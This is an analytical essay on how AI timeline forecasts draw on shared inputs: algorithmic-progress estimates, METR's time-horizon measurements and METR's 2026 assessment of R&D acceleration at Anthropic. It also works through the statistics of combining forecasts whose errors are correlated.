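By 2025, the text benchmarks in the language study were a poor guide to what leading models could do, but newer benchmarks seldom stay useful for more than a year or two. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines many benchmarks to address this. It assigns each AI model a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, then predicts the model's score from the difference between the two. The fit used 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index applies the same method to continuously updated data.

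To estimate algorithmic progress from capability, they also needed to know how much extra computation increases capability when algorithms stay the same. They estimated this from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way. Averaging across the generations gave algorithmic progress of about 6x a year. Using only Llama 2 gave 4x, and using only Llama 3.1 gave 20x. With statistical uncertainty included, the range was 1x to 50x. The central estimate uses a very large collection of scores, but it depends largely on these twelve models from one company.

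Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method. For each level of capability, Scher found the models that had reached it with less computation than any earlier model and drew a line through them. The headline figure in MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* comes from a weighted average of these lines, with weights that Scher calls subjective. The median line gives 16× per year.

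Lines fitted to estimate algorithmic progress often go through only a few points. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4, performed about as well and used roughly a fifth of the computation. A line through those two models implies progress of 5¹² a year, or more than 200 million-fold. Anson Ho, who was first author on both the 2024 and 2025 Epoch AI studies, gives this example in Epoch AI's February 2026 review, *The least understood driver of AI progress*. Ho's best guess in the review is 10x a year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 50x.

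In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small language models and removed known improvements to measure how much each contributed. Most contributed less than a factor of two. The gains also overlapped, so the improvements together gave only a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, the standard language network before 2017, rather than the 21.7-fold gain predicted by multiplying the individual results.

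The main exception was the replacement of the LSTM by the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. The Transformer setup needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTM to reach one level of loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower, more demanding level. Extrapolated to a 2023 training budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the combined efficiency gain from all the improvements was 3,360-fold, or about 2.1x a year since 2012. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of this gain came from the Transformer and the Chinchilla law's better balance between model size and data.

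The extrapolation is fragile, and none of the test models had more than 29 million parameters. Changing the difference between the Transformer's and the LSTM's scaling exponents by 25% gives totals from 485-fold to almost 36,000-fold, and a less careful version of the same test gives totals from 17-fold to 2 million-fold. The earlier 22,000-fold estimate falls within both ranges. The finding that large models gained more is much better supported than the total, because the Transformer's advantage already grew within the range of the experiments.

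These disagreements greatly change the forecast dates. If physical training computation grows fourfold a year and the gap is ten orders of magnitude, closing it takes 14 years with algorithmic progress of 1.3x a year, about 9 years at 3x and 6 years at 10x.

### Why one yearly factor may not carry over

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* writes the usual effective-compute equation as C = A × T, where C is capability, T is training computation and A is the quality of algorithms. It then gives an extreme alternative:

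C = min(A, T) × T

In this version, better algorithms help only if there is enough computation to use them. Suppose researchers have already found algorithms much better than current computers can exploit, so that A is larger than T. Capability then equals T². If computation grows fourfold a year, capability grows sixteenfold, and an analyst using the usual equation would attribute the extra factor of four to algorithmic progress, even though no algorithm had improved. If computation stopped growing, this apparent progress would stop too, but a forecasting model with a fixed 4x would keep projecting it.

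Real progress is probably somewhere between the two equations. In the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, every tenfold increase in computation roughly doubled the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM, so the efficiency figure rises as budgets grow even if the design stays the same. The result also depends on the starting point. Modern Transformers with a further improvement called mixture of experts gain about 63% a year when compared with LSTMs, but the same series of models has a constant twofold advantage over ordinary Transformers.

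Gundlach and colleagues name *AI 2027* and *GATE* as forecasts that assume efficiency improves smoothly regardless of the amount of computation. Epoch AI acknowledges in its paper on *GATE* that the model doesn't capture differences across scales. This assumption may do little harm while computation keeps growing at its past rate, because a trend fitted to the combined effect will still roughly hold. It causes errors when a modeller applies the factor from a period of rapid growth to a scenario where growth slows.

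*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, however, raises the possibility that researchers found algorithms that suit large models because companies were building large models. If budgets had stayed flat, researchers might have looked for and found methods that work better at small scales. Past data can't rule this out. The distinction may not matter for some questions. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) uses one coefficient for progress in algorithms and data to model whether developers with small budgets can catch up with the leaders. It reports that this kind of scale dependence would not change its results.

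The rate also varies by task. Astral Codex Ten attributes much of Cotra's error to the fact that AlexNet-level image recognition was easy and most of the simple improvements had already been made, while many remained for abilities at the frontier. A broad index hides differences between tasks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, a running list of its research, shows GPT-6 Astra two points ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 on the general index in September 2026, but three points behind on software engineering. Trends fitted to the two sets of scores may therefore have different slopes.

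Published halving times also differ in what they measure. The post on the nature of algorithmic progress lists three, of 8, 6 and 7½ months, with the joke that such agreement must make the conclusion solid. The 8 months come from Epoch AI's language study and the 6 from Amodei's guess, and both concern the cost of training. The 7½ months come from *The Price of Progress* (2025), which measures how fast the price of running AI at a given benchmark score falls. That price fell by 5x to 10x a year, or about 3x after adjusting for competition and cheaper hardware. A model that needs a training rate can't simply use this figure, even though it seems to confirm the other two.

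Some definitions of algorithmic progress also overlap with hardware. Suppose a company uses 60% of its chips' capacity. It adds more chips, communication delays reduce the figure to 40%, and the company rewrites its software to get back to 60%. An engineer could fairly call that a 1.5-fold improvement in software. But an outside forecaster who assumes 60% throughout has already included the gain in the estimate of computation, so multiplying that estimate by 1.5 would count the gain twice.

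*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* tries to separate the causes of one fall in training cost. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and by 2026 a small project called nanochat could match it for $73. The post roughly divides this 600-fold drop into 6x from cheaper hardware, 5x from better learning algorithms, 2.5x from engineering and 8x from better data. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or about 1.9x a year. Learning algorithms alone account for less than 1.3x a year.

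That is close to the rate Cotra assumed. If "algorithms" means network designs and training methods, Cotra's figure may have been about right for language models after the Transformer. But the date formula has to count every gain that reduces the computation required, including better data, and by that definition the figure was too low.

### Estimates of returns to research

Models in which AI speeds up its own development also need an estimate of the returns to research, r, which measures how much extra progress comes from extra effort. Doubling all the research done so far multiplies efficiency by 2^r. If r is above 1, AI systems doing research could improve faster and faster without more hardware, but if it is below 1, the process slows down.

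*GATE* uses a return of 1.25 in its software equation, taken from a 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues that covered fields such as computer vision and computer chess. It also uses a value of 0.4 to account for the progress lost when more people work at the same time. This value comes from Stockfish, a chess program with by far the best data, and *GATE* multiplies it by 0.35 to convert from labour to money. *GATE* uses the same 0.4 for hardware research, together with a return of 5.2 that Davidson estimated from graphics chips sold between 2006 and 2022. Epoch AI says it relies on the 0.4 only weakly and gives wide ranges, but the default settings use it for both software and hardware.

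Returns estimates can also use the yearly factor as an input. They compare growth in research effort with a rate of progress, and according to Epoch AI, existing estimates used the 3x from the 2024 language study. Ho now thinks 10x is closer. With the same growth in effort, r is proportional to the logarithm of the yearly factor, so this change would roughly double r, though Ho expects a "several-fold" increase. Doubling would raise an estimate of 0.6 to about 1.25, which is enough to change the forecast from fading progress to an explosion.

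Scale dependence has the opposite effect. If much of the measured progress came from larger training runs, researchers contributed less to it, and the returns to their work are lower than the estimates imply. Ho concludes that an explosion driven by software alone is less likely than it seemed before the review, but doesn't rule it out. Because the two corrections have opposite effects, updating the 3x without also changing the equation might make these models worse.

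### How separate the estimates are

Most of the estimates fall within an order of magnitude of one another, which could be a reason to trust them. Ho makes this argument in the 2026 review, noting that the studies use different approaches but all allow for rapid progress, and adding, "I doubt that's just a coincidence". The strength of this argument depends on what the studies have in common.

| Estimate | Yearly factor | Data |
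|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown, 2020 | 1.7 | Image networks, mostly retrained by the team |
| *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* | 2.5 (1.4 to 10) | ImageNet results |
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.7 (1.8 to 6.4) | Published text results and the team's own tests |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 (1 to 50) | Epoch AI's benchmark collection |
| MIRI, 2025 | 16 (median line) or 60 | Epoch AI's computation estimates, scores from Artificial Analysis |
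| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1 | The team's own training runs, dated with Epoch AI's computation trend |

The image and text studies from Epoch AI used different data, so a mistake in recording ImageNet scores couldn't have affected both. But they share two authors, and both model progress as depending only on the date. Parker Whitfill, who co-wrote the study of slower computation growth, objected that this treats all companies as having equally good algorithms at any given time. If companies with better algorithms also tend to train larger models, the fit can attribute gains to the wrong cause. Ho accepts that the true rate might be as much as nine times slower than the 2024 estimate and calls the criticism "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

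The later estimates have more data in common. Epoch AI's 2025 study used scores from Epoch AI's own benchmark collection, and Scher's study used Epoch AI's figures for training computation. *The Price of Progress* combines price and benchmark data from Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis, the company whose scores Scher used. An error in either database could therefore affect several results. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a review on LessWrong, uses the 2024 language study as a source, so averaging the review's conclusion with Epoch AI's figure would count the same work twice.

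Ho also mentions Amodei's guess and computer-vision figures reported by AI companies as support. If those figures include OpenAI's 2020 result, the two sources overlap, because Amodei started from that result when he made his guess.

Gundlach and colleagues offer the most independent check of the 2024 result, since they trained their own models. They used Epoch AI's trend of 4.1x a year only to convert scale into dates. Their results support rapid progress for companies with growing budgets but also suggest that the usual equation is wrong. The evidence that efficiency has improved by more than Cotra assumed is fairly good, but the evidence on whether the factor is 3 or 10 is poor, because the intervals are so wide that almost any two studies would appear to agree.

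### The case for a common dataset

Reuse of these estimates is not a reason for each modeller to collect separate data, because collecting it takes a lot of work. For the 2024 language study, the team went through about 200 papers and still had to leave out some 40% of the models because key information was missing. Ten modellers doing this separately would probably produce smaller collections with more mistakes. Their errors would be less alike, but each forecast would be worse.

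A maintained dataset also lets people find out why forecasts differ. Crox could replace the growth rates in Davidson's model with Epoch AI's because both used the same units. If every forecaster defined algorithmic progress differently, a ten-year difference between two models might come from the data, the definition or the equation, and nobody could easily tell which.

When many people use an estimate, more of them have a chance to find its errors. Epoch AI published the code and data for the 2024 study, and Whitfill found a bug in the code, although fixing it hardly changed the numbers. Later data had a larger effect. Epoch AI's 2026 review gives the study's interval as 1.5x to 64x a year, compared with an original upper bound of about 6x, and the central estimate is still 3x. Anyone who uses the current version gets the wider interval without having to rediscover the problem.

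Reusing published estimates only works if modellers go back to the source for updates. A model that copied a figure in 2024 still has that version's narrow interval, and the returns estimates kept using 3x after that figure's first author had switched to 10x. Modellers can avoid some of these problems by recording which version they used and rerunning their forecasts when it changes. They can also fit more than one equation to the same data, including one in which progress depends on scale, so that sharing the measurements doesn't commit everyone to the same theory.

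Companies often don't publish how much computation they used to train their best models, so studies that need this figure leave many of those models out. In the LessWrong discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, one participant expects this omission to make progress look slower than it is. If so, every forecast that uses the public data has an error in the same direction, even if the database is carefully maintained.

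## How measurements by METR became inputs to many models

Forecasters who distrusted comparisons with the brain needed another way to measure how far AI still had to go. In March 2025, METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced one, the time horizon, and three forecasting models were using it by the end of that year. In November 2026, METR published an estimate of how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, and several forecasters changed their views within about a week.

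### Computing a time horizon

METR first measures how long tasks take people. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts its results, it hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They attempt each task as quickly as they can, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the task's length. For tasks without reliable timings, it uses expert estimates or times from quality checks. The original tasks took people between one second and 16 hours.

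Next, each AI agent tries the same tasks, currently six times each. METR fits a logistic curve to the successes and failures, which in simplified form is:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, b describes how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the 50% time horizon, the value of t at which the agent is as likely to succeed as to fail. METR uses the same curve to find the 80% horizon, which can be much shorter. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours at 50% but 1 hour 10 minutes at 80%.

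METR then plots the horizons of leading models against their release dates and fits an exponential trend. In the original paper, which is the source of the seven-month doubling time, METR estimated the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. METR also tried straight-line and hyperbolic trends, but the exponential fitted much better.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about two hours. Agents usually finish several times faster, so it doesn't measure how long an AI can work unattended. An AI with a two-hour horizon also can't do every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people new to the project. METR compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in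 two hours, and someone who knew the code would probably be quicker.

### Version 1.1 and the trouble with long tasks

In January 2026 METR released version 1.1, which added long tasks and removed some flawed ones. Its fit to models released after 2023 gave a doubling time of about 4.3 months, or sevenfold growth a year. The old seven-month doubling time implied 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a LessWrong post about the release, puts recent growth at tenfold a year. Forecasters who use METR's trend can therefore assume quite different growth rates.

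In March METR corrected a mistake in its curve fitting, which lowered its time horizon estimates for recent models by up to 20%. This is a small error for a forecaster, because a 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, or six weeks of progress at the new rate.

Estimates at the long end of the scale are much less certain. A comment under *How to game the METR plot* gives the estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 as 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The post criticizes drawing large conclusions about timelines from just 14 samples in the range of task lengths that matters most. Its example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which succeeded at about 60% of one-to-two-hour tasks but had an estimated 50% horizon of 59 minutes, because its failure on every task between two and four hours pulled the whole curve down.

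In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its measurements, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If full automation of coding requires a horizon of one work-year, or about 2,000 hours, forecasters need to extend the trend about seven doublings past that limit.

The tasks also cover a narrow range of work, mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with answers that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined other areas, including self-driving and operating a computer, often with less robust data, and found similar exponential trends but very different horizons. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, and reports that AI agents do substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole.

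### What each model takes from METR

For *AI 2027*, Lifland and Jurkovic drew "heavily" on METR's report in one of their two methods. They took the starting horizon from it but chose the doubling time, target horizons and later adjustments themselves. Their doubling time of 4.5 months was close to the four months METR had suggested for 2024. The scenario's authors have since said that they formed their views on timelines, and mostly finished writing, before METR published its graph, so using an estimate as an input does not necessarily mean that it convinced the modeller.

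The AI Futures Project relied on METR more heavily from December 2025, when it began using the time-horizon trend to set its training requirement. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* explains that the modellers have to guess which horizon an Automated Coder would need. They then allow for slower growth in computation and staff, for AI's help with research, and for doublings that get easier as horizons lengthen. They argue that doublings get easier because an AI able to outperform people at tasks of any length would have an infinite horizon, so the trend must eventually curve sharply upwards.

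These additions greatly affect the forecasts. With median settings, the new model's forecast for the arrival of the superhuman coder was 2032, several years later than the *AI 2027* version's, although both used METR's time horizons. Most of the difference came from modeling how AI speeds up AI research in a new way.

The AI Futures Project revised its forecasts in its April 2026 report, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*. It switched to version 1.1 and added three new AI models to the data. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland shortened his from 5.5 to 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median for the milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030.

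Only part of that change came from METR's data. On a plain exponential trend, cutting the doubling time from 5.5 to 4 months shortens the whole wait by 27%. Kokotajlo also divided the target by three, which was a judgement about one AI system. That removes 1.6 doublings, or about six months at the new rate.

The compute-slowdown model by Whitfill and colleagues adds almost the opposite assumptions. Its equation for the future is:

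future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

The model assumes that time horizon depends on effective compute, and that algorithms improve because researchers have more computation for experiments. If horizons and computation have both grown at steady rates, halving the growth rate of computation halves that of horizons. The model also assumes that experiments, rather than labour, limit algorithmic progress, so AI systems that do research can't set off an intelligence explosion by themselves.

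The algorithms stay the same within a family of language models, so horizon should rise with computation at a constant rate on a log scale. Whitfill and colleagues tested this implication on two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single shared slope explained about 91% of the remaining variation, or 95% after a correction based on DeepMind's Chinchilla law. The researchers don't consider this decisive because the test covers only two families and the curve seems to flatten at the top.

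They then applied OpenAI's own projections of its spending on computation. This moved the projected arrival of an AI that could do month-long tasks half the time from 2029 to 2033. They projected that an AI with 80% reliability would arrive seven years later than the simple trend suggests. Besides METR's horizons, the calculation uses OpenAI's tax filings and Epoch AI's data on computation. It also produces an estimate of algorithmic progress of about 3.5x a year, which the team calls consistent with Epoch AI's 2024 language study. This gives the older figure some support, although both results depend partly on Epoch AI's data.

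Some users of METR's numbers may not realise where they come from. The time horizons on *METR Time Horizons*, a page in Epoch AI's benchmark collection, come directly from METR, so a forecast that cites Epoch AI for them has the same source as one that cites METR.

### The estimate for Anthropic

By August 2026 the AI Futures Project was giving more weight to reported speed-ups in coding than to time horizons. In November METR published a different kind of evidence about speed-ups, its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computation, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of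 its models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate from March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true multiple were near 1.3 or 3.

AECI, the published measurement used here, is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. According to the technical note *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, joined to Epoch AI's public data. To look for acceleration, the analyst fits two straight lines to the scores over time and divides the later slope by the earlier one. The result depends on Epoch AI's method as well as Anthropic's data.

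METR's central ratio was 1.9, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggests this gap may exist because the data understate Anthropic's earlier scores, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Forecasts also depend on the choice of models and trend lines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no lasting change in pace, but unreleased models make that reading hard to defend. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform* on LessWrong, redrew the graph and found that a jump plus a slope 1.63 times the old one also fit the data quite well. Progress would still have sped up in that case, but a forecaster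 extending the trend would project less progress.

METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes METR was confident that faster growth in training computation did not explain it, but thought other factors had probably played a larger role in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the reasons for the 80% because Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence" that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

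### The November forecasts

The 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues attributed to AI is consistent with these figures, since 80% of the 0.9 excess over the old pace is 0.72, and adding that to 1 gives about 1.7. If the 80% is right, the statistical interval alone gives a range of 1.4 to 2.4. Using the ratio for all developers would give only 1.3.

In August, Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, and he gave only a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029. By 10 November, all the update's authors thought it would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down substantially. They also gave a 35–65% chance that, before 2028, there would be AI that could automate all white-collar work. METR's report influenced them most, but they supported the new dates with several methods.

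| Method | Date | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Linear extrapolation of AI's "research taste", its skill at choosing experiments | July or September 2027 | METR's report |
| Exponential extrapolation of self-reported speed-up in labour | Mid-2028 | Other Anthropic data |
| Extrapolation of Anthropic's figures for automated research tasks | Late 2027 | Other Anthropic data |
| Growth in speed-up per point on the capabilities index | December 2027 | Other Anthropic data |
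| The same, assuming that all the speed-up came in the past year | July 2027 | Probably METR's report |
| Davidson's toy model | Some time in 2027 | Neither directly |
| AI Futures Model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold estimate | February 2027 | METR's report |

The methods that use METR's report share all its errors. The research-taste method also uses a simplified version of the December 2025 model's equations. The methods based on other Anthropic data could still be right if METR's estimate were wrong, but any general tendency of Anthropic or its staff to overrate Anthropic's models would affect them too.

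Davidson's toy model comes closest to a separate line of evidence. It predicts superintelligence in about a year, but that prediction depends mostly on the assumption that AI can cause an explosion by improving software alone, which METR's report can't settle. In *Updates from METR report* (2026), Davidson treats the report as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that an explosion will follow, partly because shortages of computation for experiments could still slow progress later.

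Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Benjamin Todd, who extrapolated Anthropic's automation figures to nearly full automation by the end of 2027 and described the result as "lining up with other methods". Lifland and colleagues had extrapolated the same kind of figures to late 2027. The agreement shows that the two extrapolations are similar, but it is almost no evidence about whether the figures are right.

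*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) provides a more interesting match. Cotra now works at METR but had no part in the report and had not seen the redacted evidence. She asked how much AI must speed up researchers to double the pace of overall progress. Part of that progress comes from computation, which kept its old pace, so algorithms must improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. Researchers also need computation for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Allowing for uncertainty about AI's share, Cotra used a range of 2 to 3 for algorithms, which gives 4 to 9 for labour. She raised this to about 10 because new ideas get harder to find as progress accelerates.

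Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times. The match gives Cotra's estimate some support, because benchmark scores and staff impressions are different kinds of data, but the calculation has several adjustable steps, one of which depends on the older trend estimates. If computation normally grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithmic progress must be 3.3 times faster to double the overall pace, and the square of 3.3 is about 11. If algorithms normally improve tenfold a year, the factor is 2.6 and its square is about 7.

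There are also reasons to doubt the staff's reports. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic survey and thought it provided little evidence about risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's research had found that people struggle to judge such speed-ups. Kwa (2026), a note by one METR researcher, uses the amount of code merged instead of self-reports. Anthropic's contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024, and every model that Kwa tried implied that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. The calculation assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

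### Direct measurement as a common input

There is a strong case for replacing the brain analogy with METR's horizons. Nobody could measure the horizon length in Cotra's formula, so forecasters could disagree about it by several orders of magnitude indefinitely. METR measures what AI systems can do, and each new system tests the trend. It also publishes its raw data and analysis code, which lets people find errors quickly, as they should be able to with any input that forecasters share. Critics could show how a few long tasks affected the curve, and users could see the results change when METR fixed its mistake.

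However, scrutinising the curve can't correct for the kinds of work that METR's tasks leave out. If AI systems improve fastest on self-contained tasks that a program can score, every model using METR's horizons will overestimate progress towards messier jobs. Adding more tasks of the same kind would narrow the confidence interval without removing this error. Forecasters also still have to guess how a measured horizon relates to an Automated Coder, as Kokotajlo's threefold revision shows.

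Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of AI ability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. METR's time horizon was one of the four, so the comparison is only a partly independent check on METR's measurements. Epoch AI attributed the acceleration to reasoning models, which is a different explanation from AI speeding up its own development.

The main advantage of METR's time horizons is that outsiders can repeat the analysis, which they can't yet do for most of its estimate for Anthropic. The estimate still deserves considerable weight because METR had unusually good access and the result surprised people who knew the subject well. Mowshowitz reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year, so forecasters did not just pick a number that matched their views.

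The report's focus on one company matters less for some forecasts than for others. Only one developer has to build the first Superhuman AI Researcher, and it could be Anthropic. For a model of the whole industry or of economic growth, 1.9 is less suitable because the figure across developers is 1.4. In either case, forecasters who moved their dates because of this report have added their interpretations of it, but the report still counts only once as evidence.

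The table below shows how the main models obtained five inputs. "Copied" includes published figures that a modeller shifted by a stated amount, and "own judgement" includes choices influenced by published work. The older models depend on brain-based figures and the newer ones on METR's measurements, so the two groups share few numbers.

| Model | Brain's computing power | Training requirement | Algorithmic progress | METR's time horizons | Speed-up from AI |
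|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Copied | Own judgement | Own judgement | Unused | Unused |
| Full Takeoff Model | Copied, as part of the requirement | Copied | Own judgement | Unused | Own judgement |
| Direct Approach | Unused | Copied scaling law, own judgement on human readers | Copied | Unused | Unused |
| GATE | Copied | Copied | Own judgement on the rate, copied returns to research | Unused | Own judgement |
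| AI 2027, time-horizon method | Unused | Unused | Unused | Copied start, own judgement on doubling time | Own judgement |
| AI Futures Model, December 2025 and April 2026 | Unused | Refitted, from METR's horizons | Own judgement | Refitted | Own judgement |
| Compute-slowdown model | Unused | Unused | Refitted | Refitted | Unused |
| AI Futures Model, filtered in November 2026 | Unused | Refitted | Own judgement | Refitted | Copied |

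## What agreement is worth when estimates share an error

Davidson and Epoch AI both copied Cotra's training requirement, and the AI Futures Project and Whitfill's team both fitted models to METR's time horizons. When two such models give similar dates, the second adds some evidence, but less than an independent model would. In the 1980s, decision theorists worked out how much less, for estimates of any quantity. Winkler (1981), in *Combining Probability Distributions from Dependent Information Sources*, developed a method for merging several people's probability distributions and found the result quite sensitive to how dependent the sources are. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as some smaller number of independent ones. They also calculated upper limits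 on the precision of such a set, which "tend to be remarkably low".

### The effective number of independent estimates

Suppose n forecasters each estimate the logarithm of the training requirement. Their errors average zero and have the same variance σ², and any two errors have the same correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are independent, and if r is 1, everyone makes the same error. The variance of a sum is the total of all the variances and covariances, which here means n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of rσ². Dividing the sum by n to get the mean divides its variance by n²:

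variance of the mean = [nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)r]

In *Combining Combined Forecasts*, Fernandes (2024) gets the same expression and traces it to Winkler's paper. In this symmetrical case, no other linear weighting would improve on the simple average.

The mean of k independent estimates has a variance of σ²/k. Setting the two variances equal gives the effective number of independent estimates:

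k = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Six forecasts with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 6/(1 + 5 × 0.6) = 1.5 independent forecasts. The standard error of their average is 0.82σ, twice the 0.41σ a reader would get by treating them as independent.

As n grows, k approaches but never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.6 this limit is about 1.67, so a hundred such forecasts are worth less than two independent ones.

| Correlation | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 100 forecasts | Ceiling |
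|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.66 | 1.67 |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 | 1.25 |

Adding a seventh forecast of the same kind to the six raises the effective number from 1.5 to only 1.52. Adding one with an unrelated error raises it to 2.5 if the reader gives that forecast 40% of the weight and each of the others 10%. With equal weights, the effective number would be just under 2.

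The same limit applies to combining probabilities. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012) finds that the combined opinion of any number of dependent experts can be at most 1/r times as strong as one expert's, where r is the correlation between their errors. Suppose the odds of an event start out even, and five well-calibrated experts each put its probability at 70%. If their errors are independent, someone combining their opinions should be about 99% sure. That falls to 78% if the correlation is 0.6, and to 70% if the experts are copies of one another.

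Real collections of models are less uniform than this. Jacobs (1995), in *Methods for Combining Experts' Probability Assessments*, gives an exact effective number for some arrangements of dependent experts and only upper and lower bounds for others. For a simple average of forecasts with equal variances, the formula still works if r is the average correlation over all pairs. If three of five models have a correlation of 0.8 with one another and all other pairs are uncorrelated, the average correlation is 0.24 and the simple average is worth about 2.6 independent forecasts. Giving less weight to each of the three related models raises that to 3.2. The brain-based models and the METR-based ones share few numbers, so grouping them this way probably makes more sense than choosing one correlation for the whole field.

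The correlation between the forecasts' errors, r, is hard to estimate. For five forecasts, the effective number of independent forecasts is 3.6 if r is 0.1 and 1.2 if r is 0.8, and similar dates don't show which value is closer to the truth. Estimating r directly requires many past forecasts with known outcomes. Climate scientists have enough observations to estimate effective numbers for their models, but forecasts of transformative AI have no outcomes yet.

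### Why the spread of forecasts cannot reveal a shared error

A modeller can still get some idea of r by thinking about where the errors come from. Write each forecast's error as

error of model i = s + pᵢ

where s is the shared part, the same for every model, and pᵢ is a private part that has nothing to do with s or with anyone else's private part. Two models' errors then have only s in common, so

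r = variance of s / (variance of s + variance of p)

Suppose the shared part has a standard deviation of 1 order of magnitude and the private part 0.5. Then r = 1 / 1.25 = 0.8. *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts* (2026) uses the same formula in its simulations, where standard deviations in the same two-to-one ratio also give 0.8.

Forecasts from five models of this kind differ by about 0.5 orders of magnitude, because only the private parts of their errors differ. An analyst who divides this spread by the square root of five gets a standard error of 0.22. The true standard error is the square root of 1² + 0.5²/5, or about 1.02, more than four times as large. If effective compute grows threefold each year, the analyst would expect the average date to be off by about six months, but the true figure is closer to two years.

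No statistical treatment of the five forecasts can fix this. The difference between any two of them is

(s + p₁) − (s + p₂) = p₁ − p₂

and s has gone. If all five models have a training requirement that is 100 times too high, the gaps between them are exactly what they would be if the requirement were right. Collecting more forecasts of the same kind makes the analyst more confident and hardly any more accurate. With a hundred models the apparent standard error falls to 0.05, while the true one is still 1.00.

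Economists who study professional forecasters split errors in the same way. An identity in Lahiri, Peng and Sheng (2021), in *Measuring Uncertainty of a Combined Forecast and Some Tests for Forecaster Heterogeneity*, separates the two parts once the outcome is known:

average squared error = (error of the average forecast)² + average squared distance from the average forecast

If three forecasters predict 2030, 2032 and 2034 and the event happens in 2040, their squared errors are 100, 64 and 36, which average 66.7. The average forecast is eight years too early, which accounts for 64 of the 66.7. The other 2.7 comes from disagreement among the forecasters, and is the only part anyone could have calculated before 2040. Lahiri and colleagues show that adding forecasters shrinks the part of the average's error that comes from errors specific to each forecaster towards zero, but doesn't change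 the part that comes from errors they share.

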